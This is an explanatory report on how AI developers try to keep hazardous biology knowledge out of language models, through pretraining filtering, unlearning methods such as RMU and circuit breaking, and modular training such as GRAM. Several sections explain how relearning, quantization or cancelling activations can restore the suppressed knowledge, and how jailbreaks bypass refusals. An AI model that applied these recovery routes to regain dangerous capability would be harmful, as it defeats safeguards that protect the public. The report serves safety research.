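The clearest statement that the companies' findings motivated filtering comes from outside researchers. O'Brien and colleagues begin *Deep Ignorance* with warnings from Anthropic about Claude Opus 4, OpenAI about ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had said that a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro might, within months, reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm. The researchers then point out that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind the best private ones, and present filtering as a possible safeguard for open-weight models.

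However, these warnings cannot fully explain how the project began. OpenAI's came only weeks before the paper, when the team must already have trained several models from scratch. The paper credits the idea to Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, and Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, reports that it had long interested her. Biderman also wanted to disprove the claim that training datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. The warnings made the work more urgent and gave the researchers a strong way to introduce it, but the project would probably have happened without them.

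On 19 August, Chen and colleagues published Anthropic's work on filtering, which they described as an experiment. They gave two reasons for it. The first was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they said commits Anthropic to reducing the risk that people with basic technical backgrounds, the group the ASL-3 threshold is about, could develop weapons of mass destruction. The second was that unlearning often leaves knowledge that people can still recover, or damages useful abilities. They also suggested using filtering to remove research papers that might teach a model how to deceive or sabotage its developers.

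Chen and colleagues did not mention the trial of Claude Opus 4 that had led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3 safeguards three months earlier. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to classify documents, which suggests that some of the work may have started before that trial, although researchers often keep using older models for convenience. Anthropic's tests and its filtering experiment are connected because both addressed the danger that the policy describes.

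### Testers who also helped with filtering

SecureBio, the group behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is the most direct link between testing models for dangerous knowledge and commercial filtering. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported that SecureBio had given AI companies datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering pretraining text, and that these had directly influenced the design of several frontier models.

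Mueller and Donoughe did not name the companies or the models. They said that this work reduces a model's ability to help with catastrophic misuse while preserving its beneficial abilities, but gave no measurements. Using the same experts to guide the filtering and write the tests is also a risk. If a company filters out the topics that SecureBio considers most dangerous, the model may do worse on SecureBio's tests while keeping more of the dangerous knowledge that those tests leave out. Tests written by independent experts would help show whether this has happened.

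Filtering was apparently becoming common by July 2025. That month, the industry body Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations*, which described methods that keep a model from having harmful biological abilities as common for language models. These methods include changes to a model's weights as well as to its training, so the statement does not show how many developers filter their training text.

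Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is an example of why the order of testing and filtering matters. Meta said that its protections begin with filtering the training data, and it credited this filtering, along with later training and other guardrails, for the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons. Yet Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* records elevated chemical and biological risk before mitigations. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version that reasons for longer, states that tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" for either version.

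Testers cannot switch off a pretraining filter as they can a classifier, because the model never saw the filtered text. If Meta's filter covered hazardous biology, the model still kept or acquired enough ability for Meta to remain concerned. These tests cannot have prompted the filter, because Meta ran them after training the model.

### The argument for changing the training text

The case for filtering depends on five premises:

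1. A model that learns from hazardous text stores hazardous knowledge in its weights, and later training rarely deletes it.
2. Refusals may fail against a jailbreak, or an attacker may train them away.
3. A biological attack could cause severe harm.
4. The hazardous knowledge comes from a small part of the training text, which a filter can find.
5. The loss of legitimate knowledge would be tolerable.

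O'Brien and colleagues rely on all five. The companies rely on fewer, or leave some of them unstated.

Anyone who filters text to remove knowledge assumes that the model would otherwise learn it, and this assumption is the least controversial part of the argument for filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example that a model trained on virology papers might be better at helping with potentially harmful biology. Chen and colleagues add that the knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

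How well refusals work depends on who controls the weights. OpenAI emphasised the weakness of refusals for gpt-oss, but said most of its effective measures for GPT-4o came after pretraining. Both positions are reasonable, because OpenAI could monitor GPT-4o and change its safeguards after release. Chen and colleagues mention jailbreaks but leave the effects of fine-tuning to future research, so their argument does not depend on attackers having the weights.

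SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares refusals in 52 models from 10 developers. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of dangerous biology requests, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half. This is strong evidence that developers of open models cannot yet count on refusals, though it also partly reflects how hard those developers have tried. Some closed models refuse very reliably, at least when people ask directly.

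Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both appeal to the severity of a biological attack. But severe harm is not enough to justify a filter, which must also make an attack less likely. In rough terms, a filter is worthwhile if

$$\Delta p \times H > C$$

where Δp is the amount by which the filter reduces the probability of an attack, H is the harm an attack would cause, and C is the cost of the filter, including the useful knowledge it removes. H could be enormous, so even a small Δp might be enough. However, nobody has a good estimate of Δp. The uplift trials bear on it, but their results were mixed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI found that on most of its tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. An attacker could simply use one of those models, so filtering a single open model might have little effect unless other developers did the same.

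O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works better for scientific facts than for rudeness because the dangerous knowledge comes from a small part of the text. Their stronger filter removed about one in twelve pretraining documents, and they deliberately removed too much so that they would miss less dangerous text. Chen and colleagues likewise concluded that a classifier could separate harmful from harmless text, but they said it was an open question how precisely it could do this for dual-use knowledge.

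The main objection to filtering, which OpenAI made in 2024, is that whether something is harmful often depends on context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point and adds that filtering is harder because internet text is in many languages. The objection is quite strong for biology, because a paper on how a virus spreads contains the same facts whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker reads it. Unlike a classifier that monitors conversations, a filter can't take into account what the user is asking for. Filtering therefore works best for text that hardly anyone needs for a legitimate purpose.

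For the same reason, whether the loss of knowledge is tolerable depends on who uses the model. OpenAI gave no measurements of how much useful biology GPT-4o or gpt-oss lost through filtering. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues measured this and reported little or no loss, but mostly on general tests that are much easier than a working biologist's questions. Anthropic gives approved organisations a version of its best model with fewer restrictions on biology, which suggests that it sees considerable value in keeping at least some of this knowledge.

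O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for companies that keep their weights private. They found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. That is a weakness if an attacker has the information, but a company could also use this ability by training on filtered text and giving trusted scientists a database of the missing material. The scientists would get most of the benefit of that material, while other users would have a model that had never learned it. Nobody could control access this way with an open-weight model.

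### Which released models are filtered

OpenAI has said explicitly that it removed CBRN text from the training data of GPT-4o and gpt-oss. Companies are often vaguer about newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which covers its 2026 flagship model, mentions only "safety filtering" of public datasets. OpenAI also says the composition of Astra's pretraining data helped improve the model's alignment, but this is a claim about the model's behavior and does not show that it lacks hazardous knowledge.

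Other developers describe different approaches to training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says its filters are meant to protect privacy. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first open-weight model, leaves filtering for individual types of harm to future work. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training on a general-purpose collection of text and then on examples of correct refusals.

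| Model | Developer | Weights | Reported filtering of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Private | CBRN text, among other harmful content |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Open | CBRN text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Private | Filtering that Meta credits for refusals on biological and chemical weapons; topics unspecified |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Private | "Safety filtering"; topics unspecified |
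| Gemma 4 | Google DeepMind | Open | Personal information and other sensitive data |
| Beam | Reflection AI | Open | Personal data and explicit content |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | Private | No CBRN filter specified |

A developer may filter more than it reports, so the lower rows do not show that these models learned from unfiltered biology. It is also unclear whether Anthropic removed hazardous biology from Claude's training data. O'Brien and colleagues list the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 among documents that mention filtering harmful content, but that does not establish that Anthropic removed hazardous biology. Chen and colleagues trained their own models for the experiment and did not say that Anthropic had used the filter for any released model.

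Filtering would be especially useful for open-weight models, yet gpt-oss is the only one in the table whose developer reports a CBRN filter. Developers of open models may be reluctant to give up scientific ability while competing with one another, or may doubt that filtering helps when attackers can download an unfiltered rival.

None of these companies reports having applied biology unlearning to a production model it released. Researchers have published research models with knowledge suppressed after training, including some from the *Deep Ignorance* project. Developers disclose so little that a company could have used unlearning without saying so, but the side effects that Chen and colleagues describe are a plausible reason for companies to avoid it.

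### What developers do not disclose

O'Brien and colleagues, citing documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, complain that developers who report filtering do not say precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked that the filtering had worked. Biderman told Goldman in an interview that companies could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it". She thinks they keep quiet about pretraining to protect their competitive position and because they worry about copyright claims.

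This problem extends beyond biology. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) has a category called "blackbox filtering" for developers that apply their own policies or tools without publishing the criteria. Its examples include Meta and Google.

Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. A full list of the documents a filter removed would show an attacker what to read, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered dataset as a precaution. But they published the filter's design and code, the share of text it removed and their test results. Chen and colleagues published their methods and scores, but not the size of their models or the share of text they removed. A company could also report how much text it removed and how its model's scores changed without publishing the text.

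The lack of detail makes it hard to judge whether a commercial filter does anything useful. OpenAI has not published a comparison of GPT-4o or gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. Without one, a filtered model's low score on a biology test could mean that the filter worked or that the model is weak in that area, and a high score could mean that the filter missed relevant text or that the model worked out the answers from general biology.

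*Deep Ignorance* could distinguish between these explanations because its researchers trained both kinds of model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies that will not publish such comparisons at least tell outside evaluators which topics and sources they excluded and which dual-use topics they kept. Confidentiality agreements could cover the more sensitive details. Evaluators could then test the model on the excluded topics and on neighbouring subjects where filtering might have damaged its knowledge.

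## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Developers can use unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge about biological weapons from a trained model. Most unlearning research starts from Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues released with the WMDP benchmark in 2024.

### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's *activations*, that the next layer takes as input. Unlike the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt, activations depend on the text. Li and colleagues reasoned that activations carry what the model knows about the text it is processing, so scrambling them in an early layer should leave the later layers with nothing usable.

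RMU needs two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a record of how the original behaved, and training adjusts the other. The developer picks a layer and draws a random direction u, a vector of length one that stays the same from then on. When the adjustable copy reads a document x from the forget set, training pushes its activations at the chosen layer towards a multiple of that direction:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

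Here M_new(t) stands for the adjustable copy's activations at token t, |x| is the number of tokens in the document, and c sets how large the activations should become. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that very large activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process.

Without a second term, this training would wreck the whole model. So when both copies read a document from the retain set, training penalises any difference between them:

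$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

The full loss is L = L_forget + α L_retain, where α sets the weight given to preservation. RMU disturbs the activations that hazardous biology papers produce at one layer and holds fixed those that Wikipedia articles produce at the same layer. Neither term uses right or wrong answers, and the method does not train on the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues adjusted only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it, which limits the computation needed for large models. To remove both biology and cybersecurity knowledge, they alternated between the two subjects. They left chemistry alone because they were unsure that the reduction in hazard would justify the harm to the model's other abilities.

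The table gives their results for three open models, with biology and cybersecurity both removed. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

After unlearning, the chance-corrected score was between 0.11 and 0.18, so by this test the models lost more than four-fifths of their hazardous knowledge. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, but accuracy on introductory virology fell much more. The older methods did far worse. SCRUB, the most effective of the three that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, left WMDP-Bio accuracy at 43.8%, cut MMLU by seven points and almost destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation.

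Li and colleagues also checked whether the unlearned model still held knowledge that its answers didn't reveal. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answer from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. The automated jailbreak search that had worked on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps still produced gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. Both results are encouraging, but neither test changed the model's weights.

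*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that models treated with RMU and related methods can also misbehave on a harmless question that contains a single word from the forget domain. For example, a question about the history of vaccination might cause this if it names a virus from that domain. The paper compares such words to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model. The model seems to have partly learned to malfunction when it recognises the topic, rather than to forget it.

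### Circuit breaking

Later in 2024, Zou and colleagues extended this approach from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general and called it *circuit breaking*. Training keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the original model's, as RMU does, and penalises similarity to the original activations on harmful text until the two point in unrelated directions. RMU pushes activations towards one fixed random vector, whereas circuit breaking lets them point in any direction unrelated to the original, which is why its main version is called *representation rerouting*.

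Circuit breaking is attractive because it acts on harmful content while the model is processing it. A refusal depends on the model recognising a bad request, which a jailbreak disguises. Under circuit breaking, a disguised request may still get the model to begin a harmful answer, but the answer should become incoherent as soon as the model's activations reach the states that training has rerouted. O'Brien and colleagues later combined circuit breaking with filtering.

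Whether either method counts as unlearning is debatable. In a discussion of *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal 2024 research note, a WMDP co-author wondered whether RMU was really a robust kind of refusal and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better name for it. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because their users can modify the weights as well as write prompts.

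### What happened when researchers trained the models further

Two 2024 studies found evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge in a model's weights. Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be worked out from the first set. If a model recovered those too, it must have retained them. For the methods they tried, most of the other facts came back. Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, reached a similar conclusion using WMDP. They retrained mainly on small or unrelated datasets, so that the training could not teach the model anything hazardous. Ten unrelated examples were enough to restore most of what RMU had suppressed.

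Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied a range of them to Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained each resulting model further. The table shows nine methods at one of their training settings.

| Method | WMDP-Bio after removal | Steps of further training | WMDP-Bio afterwards |
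|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 30 | 63.4% |
| Circuit breaking (representation rerouting) | 25.1% | 23 | 61.0% |
| ELM | 20.4% | 23 | 62.1% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 | 62.7% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 | 61.6% |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 40 | 62.9% |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 43 | 62.6% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 63.8% |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 70 | 61.6% |

None of the nine methods prevented relearning, although RepNoise and TAR were built specifically to resist further training. O'Brien and colleagues measured the unmodified Llama model at 72.4%, so if the two teams scored the test in comparable ways, 30 training steps recovered about four-fifths of what RMU had removed.

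The results depend on how much each training step changes the model. At the setting with the smallest changes, TAR held accuracy to 30.7% even after 510 steps, but at the next setting up, accuracy reached 60.9% after about 126 steps. An attacker can choose the setting, so a defence that works only against badly chosen ones offers little protection against deliberate attacks. It is still useful against accidents, such as a customer's harmless fine-tuning that happens to weaken a safeguard.

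Rosati and colleagues also explain why relearning is so quick. Under idealised assumptions, even the best training method of the usual kind has a guarantee of getting within ε of the lowest possible loss only after a number of steps k that satisfies

$$k \geq \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

where θ_0 is the model's starting weights, θ_* is the weights the attacker wants, and L measures how sharply the loss can curve. A defender could try to increase the distance between θ_0 and θ_*, but a pretrained model already lies close to the weights for most tasks, and methods designed to move it further away have not worked. That leaves L. Sharper curvature forces training to take smaller steps, and therefore more of them.

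Their own method, SpecDef, raises L by enlarging a few of the numbers that govern how strongly selected layers stretch their inputs. It then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same but training becomes very slow. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. However, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands a defence of this type can restore fast training, using computation that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, and they conclude that lasting protection will require a different approach.

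### How compression can bring knowledge back

Removed knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Developers and users often *quantize* a model, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. A common format uses four bits per weight, so each weight takes one of 16 values.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then compressed the resulting models to four bits. Compression restored some of the knowledge where a method based directly on gradients had achieved meaningful forgetting. The paper reports this recovery as up to 5 percentage points in one place and 6 to 7 points in another. Both figures are far below the full recovery that further training can achieve, although an earlier study the paper cites reported recovery of up to 83% after compression.

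They attribute the recovery to rounding. Unlearning spreads its changes over about eight billion weights, and to preserve the model's other abilities, it can change each weight by only about 0.000002. The closest permitted values in the four-bit format are about 0.00084 apart, nearly 400 times as far. Rounding therefore erases most of the changes, and the compressed model ends up close to a compressed copy of the original. A few weights will be near enough to a rounding boundary to move to the next value, which shifts them far more than unlearning did. This may be why recovery was only partial.

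Other methods survived compression because they had hardly changed the model, lowering accuracy on the forget set by 1.6 points on average. Applying them more strongly reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to between 23% and 25%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to between 20% and 29.5%, about what a model would score if it had lost most of its general knowledge.

Sadhu and colleagues propose MANSU, which identifies the parts of the network that contribute most to the hazardous answers. It edits only those parts, about 3% of the weights, and then enlarges any change too small to survive the rounding used to compress the model. After compression, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell by a further 4 points instead of rising, and MMLU stayed within 3 points of the original. This is an improvement, but rounding is a much easier test than an attacker because it doesn't push the model towards recovering the removed knowledge.

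They did not test RMU, and they wrongly describe it as leaving the weights unedited. RMU works by fine-tuning the weights, but it concentrates its edits in three layers, so the rounding argument may apply to it less strongly.

### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

Researchers usually think that unlearning hides knowledge but leaves most of it in the weights. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on eight months and hundreds of small experiments, found that almost every method tested made the model bad at predicting the forget set, but fine-tuning usually restored its accuracy almost at once. The report concluded that the unwanted capabilities were "merely hidden".

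The main evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge in a model is how quickly the model relearns it, since a few dozen training steps are unlikely to teach a model much virology. When the further training uses hazardous text, some of the gain might still be new learning. Łucki and colleagues ruled this out by recovering the knowledge with unrelated examples, from which the model could not have learned the answers.

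*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compared Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous prompts before and after unlearning. They diverged at the layer RMU targets, where the unlearned model's activations suddenly became much larger. The note describes this as flooding the model with "junk". When the researchers cancelled the junk, without any retraining, the model became coherent again and recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-Bio and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

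So RMU mostly hid the model's biology knowledge, but the remaining 29% of the gap could mean that some was damaged. The researchers suggested that RMU had redirected neurons the model had needed for these subjects, so cancelling the junk could not restore their original function, but their attempts to check this were inconclusive. The result also shows a limit of Li and colleagues' linear probe, which had found almost nothing in the same kind of model. When a probe finds no knowledge, that shows only that the knowledge is not in a form the probe can read.

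Sadhu and colleagues suggest measuring the difference. They score how much each connection in the relevant part of the network contributes to a hazardous answer, first in the original model (θ) and then in the unlearned one (θ′), and compare the scores:

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_{e} |s_e(\theta) - s_e(\theta')|}{\sum_{e} |s_e(\theta)|}$$

where s_e is the contribution of connection e. A value near 0 means that the original machinery is intact and something later is suppressing its output, while a value near 1 means that the machinery has gone. General damage also produces high values, so the measure needs a second check that the rest of the network still works. It also depends on finding the right connections to begin with, and researchers disagree about how reliably anyone can do that.

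Training meant to remove knowledge can hide it instead, because a loss such as RMU's measures only the model's activations or outputs, and hiding the knowledge can lower that loss just as much as destroying it. Training also tends to find small changes first, and hiding the knowledge requires only small ones. There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to train a different set of weights to imitate the unlearned model's behaviour, and the other is to control where in the weights the hazardous knowledge is stored during pretraining.

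### Training a fresh model on the outputs

Lee and co-authors took the first approach in a 2025 paper on *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. They began by fine-tuning an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, which is about the best target an unlearning method could have. A little further training still brought the unwanted ability back, because the fine-tuning had changed the model's outputs but left its old weights largely in place.

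The result changed when the imitator started from random weights. Lee and co-authors found that this new model acquired the wanted abilities and was much better at resisting relearning of the unwanted knowledge. The unlearned model's outputs no longer contain that knowledge, so a new model trained only on those outputs cannot learn it, even if it remains in the old weights.

Training a new model from scratch gives up the compute savings that make unlearning attractive. Lee and co-authors offer a compromise in which the new model starts as a copy of the unlearned one with its weights partly randomised. More randomness removes more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the rest, so developers can choose how to balance protection against compute. Distillation also doesn't correct mistakes made during unlearning. The new model learns any hazardous knowledge that still appears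 in the unlearned model's outputs, and it lacks any useful virology that the unlearned model has lost.

### Deciding where the knowledge goes

The second approach, *localization*, changes pretraining itself so that hazardous knowledge does not spread through all the weights. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets developers choose which weights learn from which text. As *Gradient Routing* explains, the developer assigns multipliers to the paths through which each piece of data sends its corrections back into the network. In its simplest form, the update for weight j after reading text x is

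$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where η is the size of the training step and m_j(x) is 1 if that weight may learn from this text and 0 if it may not. If only a reserved group of weights learns from virology papers, the developer can delete the group afterwards.

Shilov and colleagues developed this into *selective gradient masking* in 2025. They set aside part of a language model's weights for a hazardous domain and blocked the remaining weights from learning from text labelled as belonging to that domain. Anthropic describes this as its own earlier work and says it showed that dual-use knowledge can be confined to a removable part of the weights.

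Localization has an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole model trains on it. With gradient routing, once the reserved weights have become good at virology by training on some labelled papers, they also tend to pick up most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Researchers have observed this effect, called *absorption*, in several experiments but do not yet fully understand it.

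### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) presented the most developed version, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of the team work at AE Studio, which carried out the research in collaboration with Anthropic.

Each layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons through which every token passes. GRAM adds a small extra group of neurons, called a *module*, to this block for each hazardous or sensitive domain. The layer's output is a sum over the main block and the modules:

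$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

E_1 is the main block, which is always on (m_1 = 1). The other E_i are the modules, and m_i is 1 when module i is on and 0 when it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main block and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the paper, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time. When the model trains on ordinary text, the training process sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module too, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present. After training, switching off or deleting the virology module removes the model's knowledge of virology.

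How often the general weights learn from hazardous text is the most important choice. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes those weights as always frozen on such text, but in the main experiment on real data they learned from it half the time. Roland and colleagues varied this share. When the general weights never learned from the topics the model was meant to lose, the model was weaker on the topics it was meant to keep. When they always did, it was better on the topics it was meant to keep but also kept most of its ability on the others, so an intermediate share is a compromise.

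To score the results, Roland and colleagues train an ordinary model on everything and record how its prediction error on each subject falls as training proceeds. Any other model's *compute ratio* on that subject is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{baseline training needed to match this model's error}}{\text{baseline training needed to reach the baseline's final error}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts text on the subject as well as the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means that it does only as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The ratio should be near 1 for knowledge to be kept, and lower is better for knowledge to be removed.

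The first experiment used a model with 26 million weights and two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. For comparison, the researchers trained five separate models on filtered stories. They also tested two other methods. The adapter method trains a model on filtered text, then adds a small set of extra weights for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set.

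| Method | General topics | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matches filtering, while the unlearned model recovers almost everything that was removed. The ratios for removed topics look high because even a perfectly filtered model, trained on no stories about aliens, can predict most of the words in one from what it learned about children's stories in general.

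The second experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on real text. The training data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four special domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised private code. GRAM again matched filtering on general text, on the domains that were kept and on those that were removed, and it needed one training run instead of five.

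Roland and colleagues then tried to restore each removed domain by training on about half a million tokens from it, roughly 1.3% of the full model's training text on that subject. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while the training reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. This is a small budget, and they say an attacker with much more text or computing power should be expected to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model. The comparison doesn't show how much protection GRAM or filtering would give against such an attacker.

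The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with virology as the only domain kept. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size, and with both methods larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed domains. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model of each type at 2 and 5 billion weights, and a change in training procedure inflated GRAM's virology result at 5 billion.

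Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post about the paper that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The compute ratio falls because their unfiltered baselines improve faster. For safety, the absolute level matters more, because a model far behind its unfiltered twin can still be good enough to help an attacker.

GRAM and the adapters performed about equally in the main tests, and adapters are simpler to add to an existing training process. GRAM did better in two situations. With all four modules switched on, it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas combining several adapters worsened performance in every subject. And when the researchers hid the labels on half of the training text, GRAM's ratio on removed domains was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, though its general performance was slightly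 worse. Roland and colleagues attribute the second result to absorption. That test may make GRAM look better than it would in practice, because they hid labels without regard to content, while a real classifier misses the documents that are hardest to recognise. They list this kind of error as a topic for future study.

### One model for vetted users and another for everyone else

GRAM is attractive in practice because it allows access control. A single training run with four modules gives 16 versions of a model, since each module can be on or off. A company could switch on the virology module for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and leave it off for the public. Anthropic currently separates Mythos 5.2 from Fable 5.2 mainly with classifiers, whereas with GRAM the public version would lack the knowledge itself.

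For an open-weight model, the developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. According to AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to the research as a promising way to make such models safer. Keeping the modules for trusted users carries a risk that filtering avoids, because the complete model remains on the company's servers. A thief who copied it, or an engineer who switched on the wrong module, would release the hazardous version.

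Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It has not tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models or in a production training process. It has not used the method in any Claude model and is "not sure it ever will". The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, fewer than the research models O'Brien and colleagues trained for *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues also say the method would add engineering complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

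Anthropic also acknowledges that the experiments measured only how well the models predict the next token, which is a reasonable measure of general ability but a doubtful one of hazardous knowledge. Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module raises the model's error mainly on a small number of specialised words. Most of a paper is ordinary English, so the average error over a whole paper is a poor indicator of whether the model could answer a virologist's question. Running WMDP-Bio on the models with the virology module on and off would be a more direct test.

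The models in these experiments had only been pretrained. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether post-training, which turns a model into a useful assistant, would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. GRAM does not solve the problem of dual-use knowledge either. Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

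## Models trained with and without the hazardous text

Roland and colleagues used filtered models as the standard that GRAM had to match, but they measured only how well those models predict text. Two earlier projects, both from August 2025, tested filtered models on questions about hazardous knowledge. Anthropic ran one, and EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the other, *Deep Ignorance*. Each team trained one model on filtered text and another of the same design on unfiltered text, so a large difference between their scores should come from the filter.

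### How Anthropic chose its filter

Chen and colleagues needed a classifier to score every pretraining document for harmful CBRN content, so that they could remove the documents above some threshold. They compared methods that need very different amounts of compute. The method that needs the least measured how densely names from a list of sensitive CBRN terms appeared in a document. FastText, which needs a little more, learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of words are typical of harmful documents. Two other methods used language models to apply a *constitution*, a written description of the content to catch. One used a small model that the team trained on labelled examples, and the other gave the constitution to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, and asked it to flag violations.

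They also tried a method based on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a document of n tokens:

$$\mathrm{PP}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens each time. Chen and colleagues made a "canary" model that specialised in harmful CBRN text, either by training it on such text or by putting examples in its prompt. If the canary's perplexity on a document is much lower than an ordinary model's, the document probably resembles the harmful text.

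Comparing the classifiers required documents with known labels. None existed, so the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. The harmless documents were its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the same model that does not refuse. The team then calculated each classifier's F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

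Here P is *precision*, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and R is *recall*, the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Sonnet with the constitution in its prompt scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The team used the small model because running Sonnet over the whole pretraining collection would have cost too much.

The team also tested two additions to the small-model filter. One was the list of names, and the other was a second step in which Sonnet judged the documents. Adding the list made no consistent difference to the trained models, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the same documents. The two-step filter included the classifier with the highest F1 score, but the model trained on its output did slightly better on the CBRN questions than the model trained on unfiltered text.

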